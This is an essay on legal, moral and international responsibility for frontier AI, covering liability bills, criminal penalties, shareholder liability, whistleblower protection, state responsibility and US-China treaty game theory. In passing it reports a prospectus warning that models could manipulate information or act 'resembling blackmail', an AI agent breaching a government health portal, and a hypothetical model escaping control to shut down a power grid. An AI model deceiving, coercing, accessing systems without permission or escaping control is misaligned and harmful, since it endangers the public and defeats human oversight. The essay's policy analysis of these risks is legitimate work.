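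The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would usually direct victims' claims to the developer. Deployers could ask a court to dismiss the case against them if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product counts as a developer, so the software firm that altered the model would qualify. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, by contrast, the original developer would remain the manufacturer unless the alteration was both substantial and unforeseeable, and removing safety training is easy to foresee.

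Criminal penalties need more caution. Experts at a panel for congressional staff in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent had broken the law (Keith 2026, *Panel*). They also expected liability to be hard to establish when several parties had modified an open model.

### Shields for developers who follow the rules

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" governments could offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In principle, a company that does not fear lawsuits can be open about its practices. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would apply this idea to tools for doctors, lawyers and other professionals. A developer that published enough about how its model worked would be protected when a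 professional relied on it wrongly, unless the developer had acted recklessly or wilfully.

Lummis's bill makes sense when the professional can check the answer, as a doctor can compare a suggested dose with a patient's records, but less sense when the fault is invisible from outside. The Fulcrum describes a broader federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That framework would protect the developer in the hospital example even if the developer knew how easily others could remove its safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI has told senators that existing law already does too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse.

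A company's protection from lawsuits should depend on what it did to earn it. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that the FDA had approved after a full review. A year later it let a musician who had lost her arm sue a drug company, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. No American agency reviews AI models as thoroughly as the FDA reviews such devices. Giving AI companies immunity in return for a published report would therefore greatly weaken victims' ability to sue and do little to improve safety. Courts usually treat obeying a safety rule as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, and a legislature could treat AI audits the same way.

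### Moving the bill by contract

Companies can also shift liability among themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest developers of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The wholesaler's rival never signed those terms, so it could still sue the developer. But if the wholesaler had promised to reimburse the developer for such claims, it would end up paying the whole $3 million, even if a court had blamed it and the developer equally.

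There is a reasonable case for letting a developer shift liability to its customer by contract. Suppose a wholesaler can insure against break-ins for $1,000 a year, while the developer would have to add $1,500 to its price to cover the same risk. Both companies gain if the wholesaler takes the risk and pays the lower price. But this holds only if the customer can judge the danger and bargain over the terms, and a small company buying access to a frontier model can do neither. Shifting liability also weakens the developer's reason to fix the model, which may be the cheapest way to prevent the harm when the model is widely used.

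Several proposals would restrict such contracts. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would bar enforcement of terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations". Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, though companies can generally still agree on who reimburses whom. The Future of Life Institute's model product bill would go further and void business-to-business contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to someone else.

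## Can executives, researchers and investors be held responsible for building it?

A company can pay damages or pass them on to customers, but only the people who decide what it builds can go to prison. In September 2026, some of those people said publicly how dangerous they thought their work was. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. A few hours later, Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, wrote that the field did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that senior employees were generally the most worried.

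### Is taking the risk already a wrong?

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would still say the man wronged the stranger by putting him at risk of death. In many American states this would be reckless endangerment, a crime that requires danger but no injury.

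Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, which is about 1% a year. If he is right, AI more than doubles the average person's chance of dying in a given year, which is otherwise about 0.75%.

Exposing others to risk can't be wrong in itself, though, because ordinary life is full of it. A ten-mile drive in the United States has roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of killing somebody, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, since pedestrians also rely on ambulances and deliveries, and drivers all follow the same rules. Superintelligence might bring larger benefits, but a few companies are choosing the risk for everybody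 else.

Developers can reply that the people at risk stand to gain, as in Bostrom's comparison with surgery on a dying patient, but a surgeon still needs the patient's consent. Developers can't ask eight billion people individually, and a rule requiring everyone to agree would also have stopped the railways, so consent would have to come from some collective decision.

Perhaps voters have already consented to the risk by tolerating the work. Congress has heard the warnings and could have halted development, and the companies are acting openly and within the law. That is some evidence of consent, but it is weak. Congress often fails to act because it is deadlocked, most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and about 96% of the people exposed to the risk live outside the United States.

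Honest disagreement about the odds is a better defence. Someone who believes, like Jerry Kaplan, that extinction by AI is science fiction doesn't think he is gambling with anyone's life. Yet if blame depended only on belief, a developer could avoid it by refusing to think about the danger. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of his doubts without an inspection, and sends the ship to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought him guilty, however sincere he was, because he had no right to his belief. He would have been just as guilty, in Clifford's view, if the ship had arrived safely.

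By Clifford's standard, a sceptic who has examined the evidence and answered his colleagues' warnings may be wrong without being guilty, but a developer who accepts odds like Hubinger's and keeps building needs a different defence.

### "If I don't, somebody else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the usual defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, correctly, that somebody equally good would take the job if he refused.

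Glover distinguished this from the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover held each bandit responsible for a fraction of the total harm. On this view, a researcher who is one of a thousand people working on a model can't excuse herself because her contribution was small.

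Glover took the argument about replacement more seriously. If another scientist really would do exactly the same work, a refusal may save nobody, and he was wary of refusing just to avoid personal guilt. But he also saw that one person's choice can influence others.

Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work, and an older colleague offers him a job in a weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would tell George to accept. Williams doubted this was right, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do.

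George's situation is close to that of a careful AI company, which claims that the outcome will be safer if it is at the frontier than if it leaves the work to others. Suppose, in an invented example, that three careless companies are racing to build superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% whichever wins. A careful fourth company joins, has an equal chance of winning, and would reduce the risk to 10% if it did. The overall risk falls to 17.5%. But a fourth competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. If hurrying raises the risk from a careless winner above about 23.3%, the careful company's entry increases the overall risk.

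Nobody knows whether Anthropic has reduced the danger or added to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which suggests that its example helped. Yet OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so the aim of building AI more safely has already brought two leading competitors into the race. Dario Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety, and that he now thought they also had to slow down.

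Coxon's resignation is a useful test of whether one person can make a difference. Anthropic can presumably replace him, and nobody has shown that his departure delayed a model. But new bipartisan efforts in Congress began the week after he and other employees spoke out, and hiring a replacement doesn't undo that. Part of the effect probably came from novelty, so a fiftieth resignation would attract far less attention. Top researchers may also be hard to replace. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that Meta didn't think it could easily find others as good.

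Other employees stayed in their jobs and endorsed the Sanders ban. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe", according to the Los Angeles Times. A person can reasonably refuse to stop alone while asking for a law that would stop everybody. But Scholz would need a further reason to keep contributing in the meantime, such as influence over how the company behaves.

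Companies that blame their rivals for the race should likewise welcome rules that bind them all. Altman has said that no amount of competitive pressure justifies recklessness, but OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill makes its position less convincing.

### Prison, and for whom

Criminal law usually grades offences by the offender's state of mind. People act knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing, recklessly when they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed.

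| Law or proposal | Who could be guilty | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own | Breaking the ban or the pause | Reckless |
| Khanna's planned bill | Company employees | Disabling safeguards, or deploying an unauthorised system | Knowing, at least for deployment |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Operators of AI agents | Running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Knowing, as to running the agent |
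| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers of AI agents | Failing to install reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Existing nuclear weapons law | Anyone | Taking part in unauthorised development of an atomic weapon | Knowing |

The Sanders bill has the longest announced prison sentence of the three proposals, up to 20 years. Companies could also lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide. Sanders and Casar call the prison term similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but federal law punishes that crime with 25 years to life. Twenty years is the maximum for the related crime of helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons programme.

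But the nuclear crime requires knowledge, and people who develop an atomic bomb almost always know they are doing so. A researcher could train a model without knowing that it would exceed people in most fields. She would be guilty under the Sanders bill if she consciously ignored a substantial chance that it would, and a jury would have to decide whether she had, using a disputed definition of superintelligence.

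The pause would be easier to enforce because a company can count the operations used to train a system. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) explains that it would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that companies would later need a charter to build them. The closest nuclear comparison is operating a reactor without a licence, which carries up to ten years in prison if done wilfully and without intent to harm the United States. The Sanders bill would therefore punish work on the forbidden technology less severely than nuclear law does, but it could punish unlicensed work more severely.

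Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said in September that people who create an AI that breaks the law should face "liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). His planned Human Control Over AI Act would punish employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, as Stan reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). CNBC's description, quoted in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, uses the word "knowingly" only for deploying an unauthorised system. Courts usually require proof of a guilty mind for a serious crime even when the statute doesn't mention it, but Khanna should state the requirement in the bill, because engineers sometimes switch off a log for harmless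 reasons. He should also make sure the offence covers managers who order employees to disable safeguards.

Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations. Under international law, that crime requires an attack on civilians and a perpetrator who knows of the attack, so an accident would not count. Khanna's version appears to depend more on the harm the model causes.

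Senator Murphy says his bill with Hawley would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or face prison, according to MeriTalk. Developers are usually companies, so prosecutors would have to connect the crime to the chief executive personally. The food and drug law of 1938 offers a way to do that. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it. He was fined $250. A court would be much less comfortable using that test to imprison someone for years.

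The best argument for personal penalties is that a company can run out of money and insurance can't keep an executive out of prison. The threat of prison could deter even an executive who already thinks his product could kill him. That death seems remote to him, and perhaps unavoidable if a rival goes ahead, whereas he could be prosecuted within months for training without a permit, even if the model were harmless.

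Legislators should therefore attach the penalty to an act that investigators can check. If guilt depended on what an executive believed about extinction, prosecutors would begin with Amodei's one-in-four estimate, and lawyers would advise other executives not to give one. The Common Dreams essay on Anthropic's share sale more practically proposes making executives and directors personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings, and barring the company and its insurers from paying on their behalf. Carelessness is a reasonable basis for damages, but prison should require at least recklessness and could apply only to work done after the law passed.

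### What shareholders can lose

A shareholder can normally lose no more than she paid for her shares. If she invests $10,000 in a company that causes $1 trillion in damage, she loses $10,000, and the victims can't claim her other assets. Limited liability lets people invest in businesses they can't supervise. The Common Dreams essay argues that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will cover harm to outsiders, and that this assumption fails in a catastrophe.

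Anthropic reportedly hopes to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion. According to the essay's account of Reuters' reporting, the company's draft prospectus warns investors about the risk of catastrophe, and also that its models could "conceal or manipulate information" and behave in ways "resembling blackmail". These warnings may protect the company if its shareholders sue, since they will have known the risks, but the warnings do nothing for people who own no shares and face the same danger. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, can delay the offering but can't block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

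Investment can also make it harder for developers to stop. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, so it could owe roughly $414 billion even if it paused. The essay proposes barring frontier developers from selling shares to the public until Congress acts, and then requiring a federal licence to sell them. That would give Congress some leverage, but private investors could still fund the companies, and private companies disclose less than public ones.

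Some legal scholars would hold shareholders personally liable. In 1991 Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that when a company can't pay the people it has injured, its shareholders should cover the rest in proportion to their holdings. A shareholder with a $10,000 stake in a $2 trillion company would owe $40,000 if victims were still owed $8 trillion after the company had spent everything. Until 1931, California had a similar rule that made shareholders liable for their share of company debts.

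If investors could be billed for a disaster their company caused, a reckless company's share price would fall. Critics reply that investors would shift their shares to owners whom American courts can't reach, and that collecting $40,000 each from millions of households after a disaster would be slow and often cruel. Congress could limit the rule to investors with large stakes or board seats, who can influence what the company builds.

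Responsibility also depends on whether an investor buys new or existing shares. An investor who buys new shares in an offering helps pay for the next model, whereas one who buys existing shares from another investor gives the company no money, and someone else would probably have bought them anyway.

### Protecting the people who warn

If researchers have a duty to refuse or report reckless work, they need to be able to do so safely. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a dangerous AI system usually breaks no law. A licensing law would also protect more whistleblowers by giving them violations to report.

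California's SB 53 already goes further. It bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. But it covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, and it protects reports to officials and managers, not public posts like Coxon's.

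The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend protection nationwide and cover reports of serious dangers, including dangers that no other law forbids. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and enters the House in January, also wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring.

Harsh penalties can discourage the honesty these laws try to protect. An engineer who has switched off a safeguard by mistake may hide it if admitting it could mean prison. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Congress could similarly protect an engineer who promptly reports disabling a safeguard by mistake, and keep the criminal penalty for anyone who disables one deliberately or covers it up.

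## What are states responsible for?

An American law can send an American executive to prison, but it does little about a Chinese company. People in Kenya who face the risks of an American model cannot vote in American elections. Governments have to settle these problems among themselves, and they are not neutral, because many of them also buy AI, invest in it or hope to build it.

### When the regulator is also a customer

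In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A government acting only as a safety regulator would have had little reason to punish a developer for limiting how its product could be used.

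Governments also fund the industry's growth. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, so it now profits when chip sales rise and loses money when regulation slows them.

Belfield wants states to build AI as well as regulate it. The United States and its allies would develop the most powerful models in a joint project with companies, at a few heavily guarded sites. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a technology company or a single country. But the governments that set the safety rules would then be applying them to their own work, and the Atomic Energy Commission compromised on safety even when it only had to promote other people's reactors. To address this, Belfield proposes outside inspections by an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would also share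 the technology's benefits, so it too would have to balance two aims.

### Harm that crosses a border

In the 1920s and 1930s a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took its complaint to the Canadian government. An arbitration panel ruled in 1941 that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious and clearly proven injury by fumes in another country. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the panel limited the smelter's future emissions.

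The International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The court held that a country must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other countries. A country owes due diligence, meaning the care one can reasonably expect of a government with its knowledge and means, but it does not have to prevent every injury.

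The closest precedent for state responsibility over AI may be the case of the *Alabama*, a warship that a British yard was building for the Confederacy in 1862. American diplomats told the British government what the ship was for, but officials hesitated, and it escaped and captured or burned more than 60 American vessels. Ten years later a tribunal in Geneva found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million. The government had not built the ship or sent it to sea, but it had been warned in time to act.

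Governments are now receiving warnings about AI, some from their own experts. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government that has read such a warning would find it hard to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

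It is less clear whether the duty covers a break-in by an AI agent. Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. France and the Netherlands treat due diligence as binding in cyberspace, while the United States and Britain have doubted that it is. Australia would also have to show that the United States knew or should have known about the danger and could have done something about it.

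The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, wrote articles in 2001 on preventing harm across borders. The articles would require a government to authorise a hazardous activity beforehand, assess the risk to other countries and notify those likely to be harmed. The authorisation requirement is close to the licence that Congress has declined to create. But governments never turned the articles into a treaty, and they apply only to harm with physical consequences, such as a poisoned river. They might cover a model that shut down a power grid, but probably not one that copied medical records.

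A country with a good claim may have no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both governments have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China has done so for disputes in general.

### Why a company's acts are not its government's

Under the commission's better-known 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for an act that breaches an international duty and is attributable to it. Acts of soldiers, ministers and officials are attributable to the state, as are those of a private body that the law has given governmental powers and of anyone acting on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. Someone else's act also becomes attributable if the government later adopts it as its own. These articles aren't a treaty either, though courts accept much of their content as binding custom.

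The rule covers nothing else that private people do. Without that limit, a government would be responsible for every fraud its citizens committed abroad, and would have an excuse to supervise them all.

Giving a group money and equipment is not enough to meet the test of control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that it was not responsible for their abuses of civilians because it had not controlled the operations in which they happened. By that standard, a government that only buys an AI company's models or owns its shares is not responsible if the company's AI agents break into a network. The government would be responsible if its army directed those agents against a foreign network. The member governments of Belfield's joint project would probably be directly responsible as well,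 because they would control the work.

The ordinary rule makes governments responsible for AI companies mainly when the governments themselves fail to be diligent. A government that deliberately learned little about its companies would be harder to hold responsible than one with good inspectors, although courts can ask what it should have known.

### The exception for rockets

Space law is stricter. In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Under their compromise, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, companies may take part, but each government is responsible for its country's activities in space, including private ones, which it must authorise and continually supervise.

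Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object into space, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim need not prove carelessness, and there is no cap on damages. For collisions in space, where everyone has accepted some risk, liability depends on fault.

Canada made the best-known claim in 1979, after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up and scattered radioactive debris over its north. It asked for about C$6 million, less than half of what the search and clean-up had cost, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The payment was slow and partial, but Canada did not have to investigate how Soviet engineers had designed the reactor.

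Governments that may have to pay for damage have a reason to supervise the companies that could cause it. The United States, for example, requires American launch companies to hold a federal licence and carry up to $500 million of insurance against claims by third parties.

Suppose governments copied this rule for AI, and an American model then escaped and shut down Japan's power grid, causing $300 billion in damage. Japan would have to prove only that the model was American and had caused the damage, rather than prove a failure of American diligence, as ordinary law requires. The US government would owe the whole $300 billion. If the developer could repay only $200 billion, taxpayers would lose the other $100 billion, so Congress would have a strong financial motive to license and inspect developers before anything went wrong. The rule would also help with companies that couldn't pay for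 the damage they caused, since the US government collects about $5 trillion a year, but it would not help after an extinction.

Copying the convention word for word would leave gaps. It covers death, injury and damage to property, so data theft would probably fall outside it. It also excludes citizens of the launching country, who have to rely on their own law.

The harder problem in applying the space convention to AI is deciding which country "launched" a model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The space convention lets a victim claim full compensation from any launching country, and those countries then divide the cost among themselves. Applied to AI, that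 rule could make the United States pay for harm caused by anyone who downloaded an American model, for as long as copies existed. Governments would then have good reason to ban open release.

Few governments would sign such a treaty for AI today. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each imagine the other's debris landing on its territory, and neither had much of a private launch industry. With AI, the two countries whose signatures matter most would also owe the most in compensation. Tran finds useful models in strict liability and in the shared funds that pay for nuclear accidents, but proposes no institution because rivalry between states makes agreement on binding liability unlikely.

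### "If we stop, China wins"

The same rivalry produces the most influential objection to preventive rules. A country that restrains only its own companies may hand the lead to a rival. If superintelligence brings decisive military or economic power, the careless country would then dictate terms to the careful one, and the world would be no safer. Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. If so, China has little reason to agree to stop.

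A simple game with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Two countries each choose whether to race or restrain their companies. If both restrain, slower progress is worth 6 to each. If one races alone, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 10, which is worth 5 on average. Both countries would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it, so each payoff falls by 100 times the chance of a catastrophe.

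| | No risk of catastrophe | 6% risk if one races, 9% if both do | 6% risk if one races, 12% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | Racer 10, other 0 | Racer 4, other −6 | Racer 4, other −6 |
| Both race | 5 each | −4 each | −7 each |

With no risk, each country does better by racing, because it gets 10 instead of 6 if its rival holds back and 5 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation the race objection describes.

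Fear of a shared loss changes the game. In the middle column a country does best by copying its rival. Restraint earns 6 against a rival that restrains, where racing would earn only 4, but against a rival that races it is better to race and lose 4 than to hold back and lose 6. If *p* is the chance that the rival will restrain, restraint is the better choice when:

6*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

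That is true when *p* is above one half. Each country needs to think the other will more likely than not hold back, but neither has to be generous. In the last column, the second racer adds so much danger that a country should hold back even if its rival does not.

Verification can help even when nobody fears a catastrophe. Suppose both countries promise to restrain, and inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. The cheat then expects 10(1 − *d*) + 5*d*, or 10 − 5*d*. This is less than the 6 it gets for honesty only if *d* is above 80%, a rate few inspectors can reach. But if a cheat that was caught also lost its supply of advanced chips and ended up with nothing, any chance above 40% would be enough. A modest fear of catastrophe also lowers the detection rate needed, even without the loss of chips. With a 2% risk if one country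 races and 3% if both do, the cheat expects 8 − 6*d*, so a chance of discovery above one in three will deter it.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 100 instead of 10, a country would prefer joint restraint only if the risk exceeded 94%. Someone who values a lead in superintelligence that highly and doubts the danger can consistently oppose a treaty. The underlying disagreement is about whether the winner would control what it had built. If Altman and Brockman are right that even a well-behaved system could escape human control, a country that finished first might gain nothing.

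The two sides can also hold different beliefs. If one government fears a catastrophe, as in the middle column, and the other sees no risk, the sceptic will race and the worried government's best reply is to race as well, even though it expects the race to harm it. Evidence that persuades a sceptical rival therefore benefits both countries. However, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race among AI developers and finds that it can become more dangerous when each team knows how much progress the others have made.

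### Proposals for a treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, to the Trump ally Steve Bannon. The statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would inspect whom, which helped people who agree on little else to sign it.

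The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, set out the details a month later in a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so anyone secretly breaking the ban would have to hide a much larger cluster.

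MIRI's draft addresses the weakness in the first column of the game by relying on inspection instead of trust. It would also forbid research on better training methods, which is harder to enforce because inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas. MIRI accepts that better methods could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Belfield's alternative, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the international agency had certified their AI regulation. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check its location. The agreement resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries civilian nuclear technology if they forgo the bomb. But this incentive works only on countries that need to import chips. Bessent said in November that China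 was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is building its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The incentive will weaken as China catches up.

No proposal gives a satisfactory answer to what happens if a powerful country refuses to comply. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, which China and the United States can each veto.

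### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI in May 2024, when Biden was president. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held new talks in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Since the U.S. government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, the American name doesn't mean the two governments have discussed limits on systems that outperform humans.

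Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

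The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement between the presidents, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase could exclude most decisions made in a war. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is still broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

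Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. An AI agent entering a website in the other country without permission would probably be one such incident. Congress has not passed a reporting requirement, so the US government might learn of an escape from the news and have no information to give Beijing. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship allows.

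Neither country has agreed to slow down, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In terms of the game, the talks could still matter if shared test results changed what each side believed about the danger. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

### What other countries can do

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". Its four principles are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own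 AI law. Waiting spares British companies a burden their rivals don't carry, but it leaves Britain asking other countries to accept duties it has not imposed at home.

Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Some people close to the British plans therefore talk of a "coalition of the willing", according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr that relays Politico's reporting.

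A coalition of middle powers could act without Washington's consent. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members let a company into their combined markets only if it accepts testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The countries would also pool money for safety research and share incident reports.

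Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, a third of it in those countries. It would gladly spend $200 million on tests to protect $20 billion in sales. It would be much less willing to give up superintelligence to protect those sales if it expected the technology to be worth trillions, so the coalition can probably use market access to get inspections but not a ban. A rule about products also doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for itself, unless the coalition makes market access depend on how the developer tests and guards its internal models too. The United States could retaliate with tariffs or cut off the coalition's access to American models, as it did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June.

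LaForge and Orr look to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 for agreement on limits that no developer may cross. The Manchester summit will be held on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.
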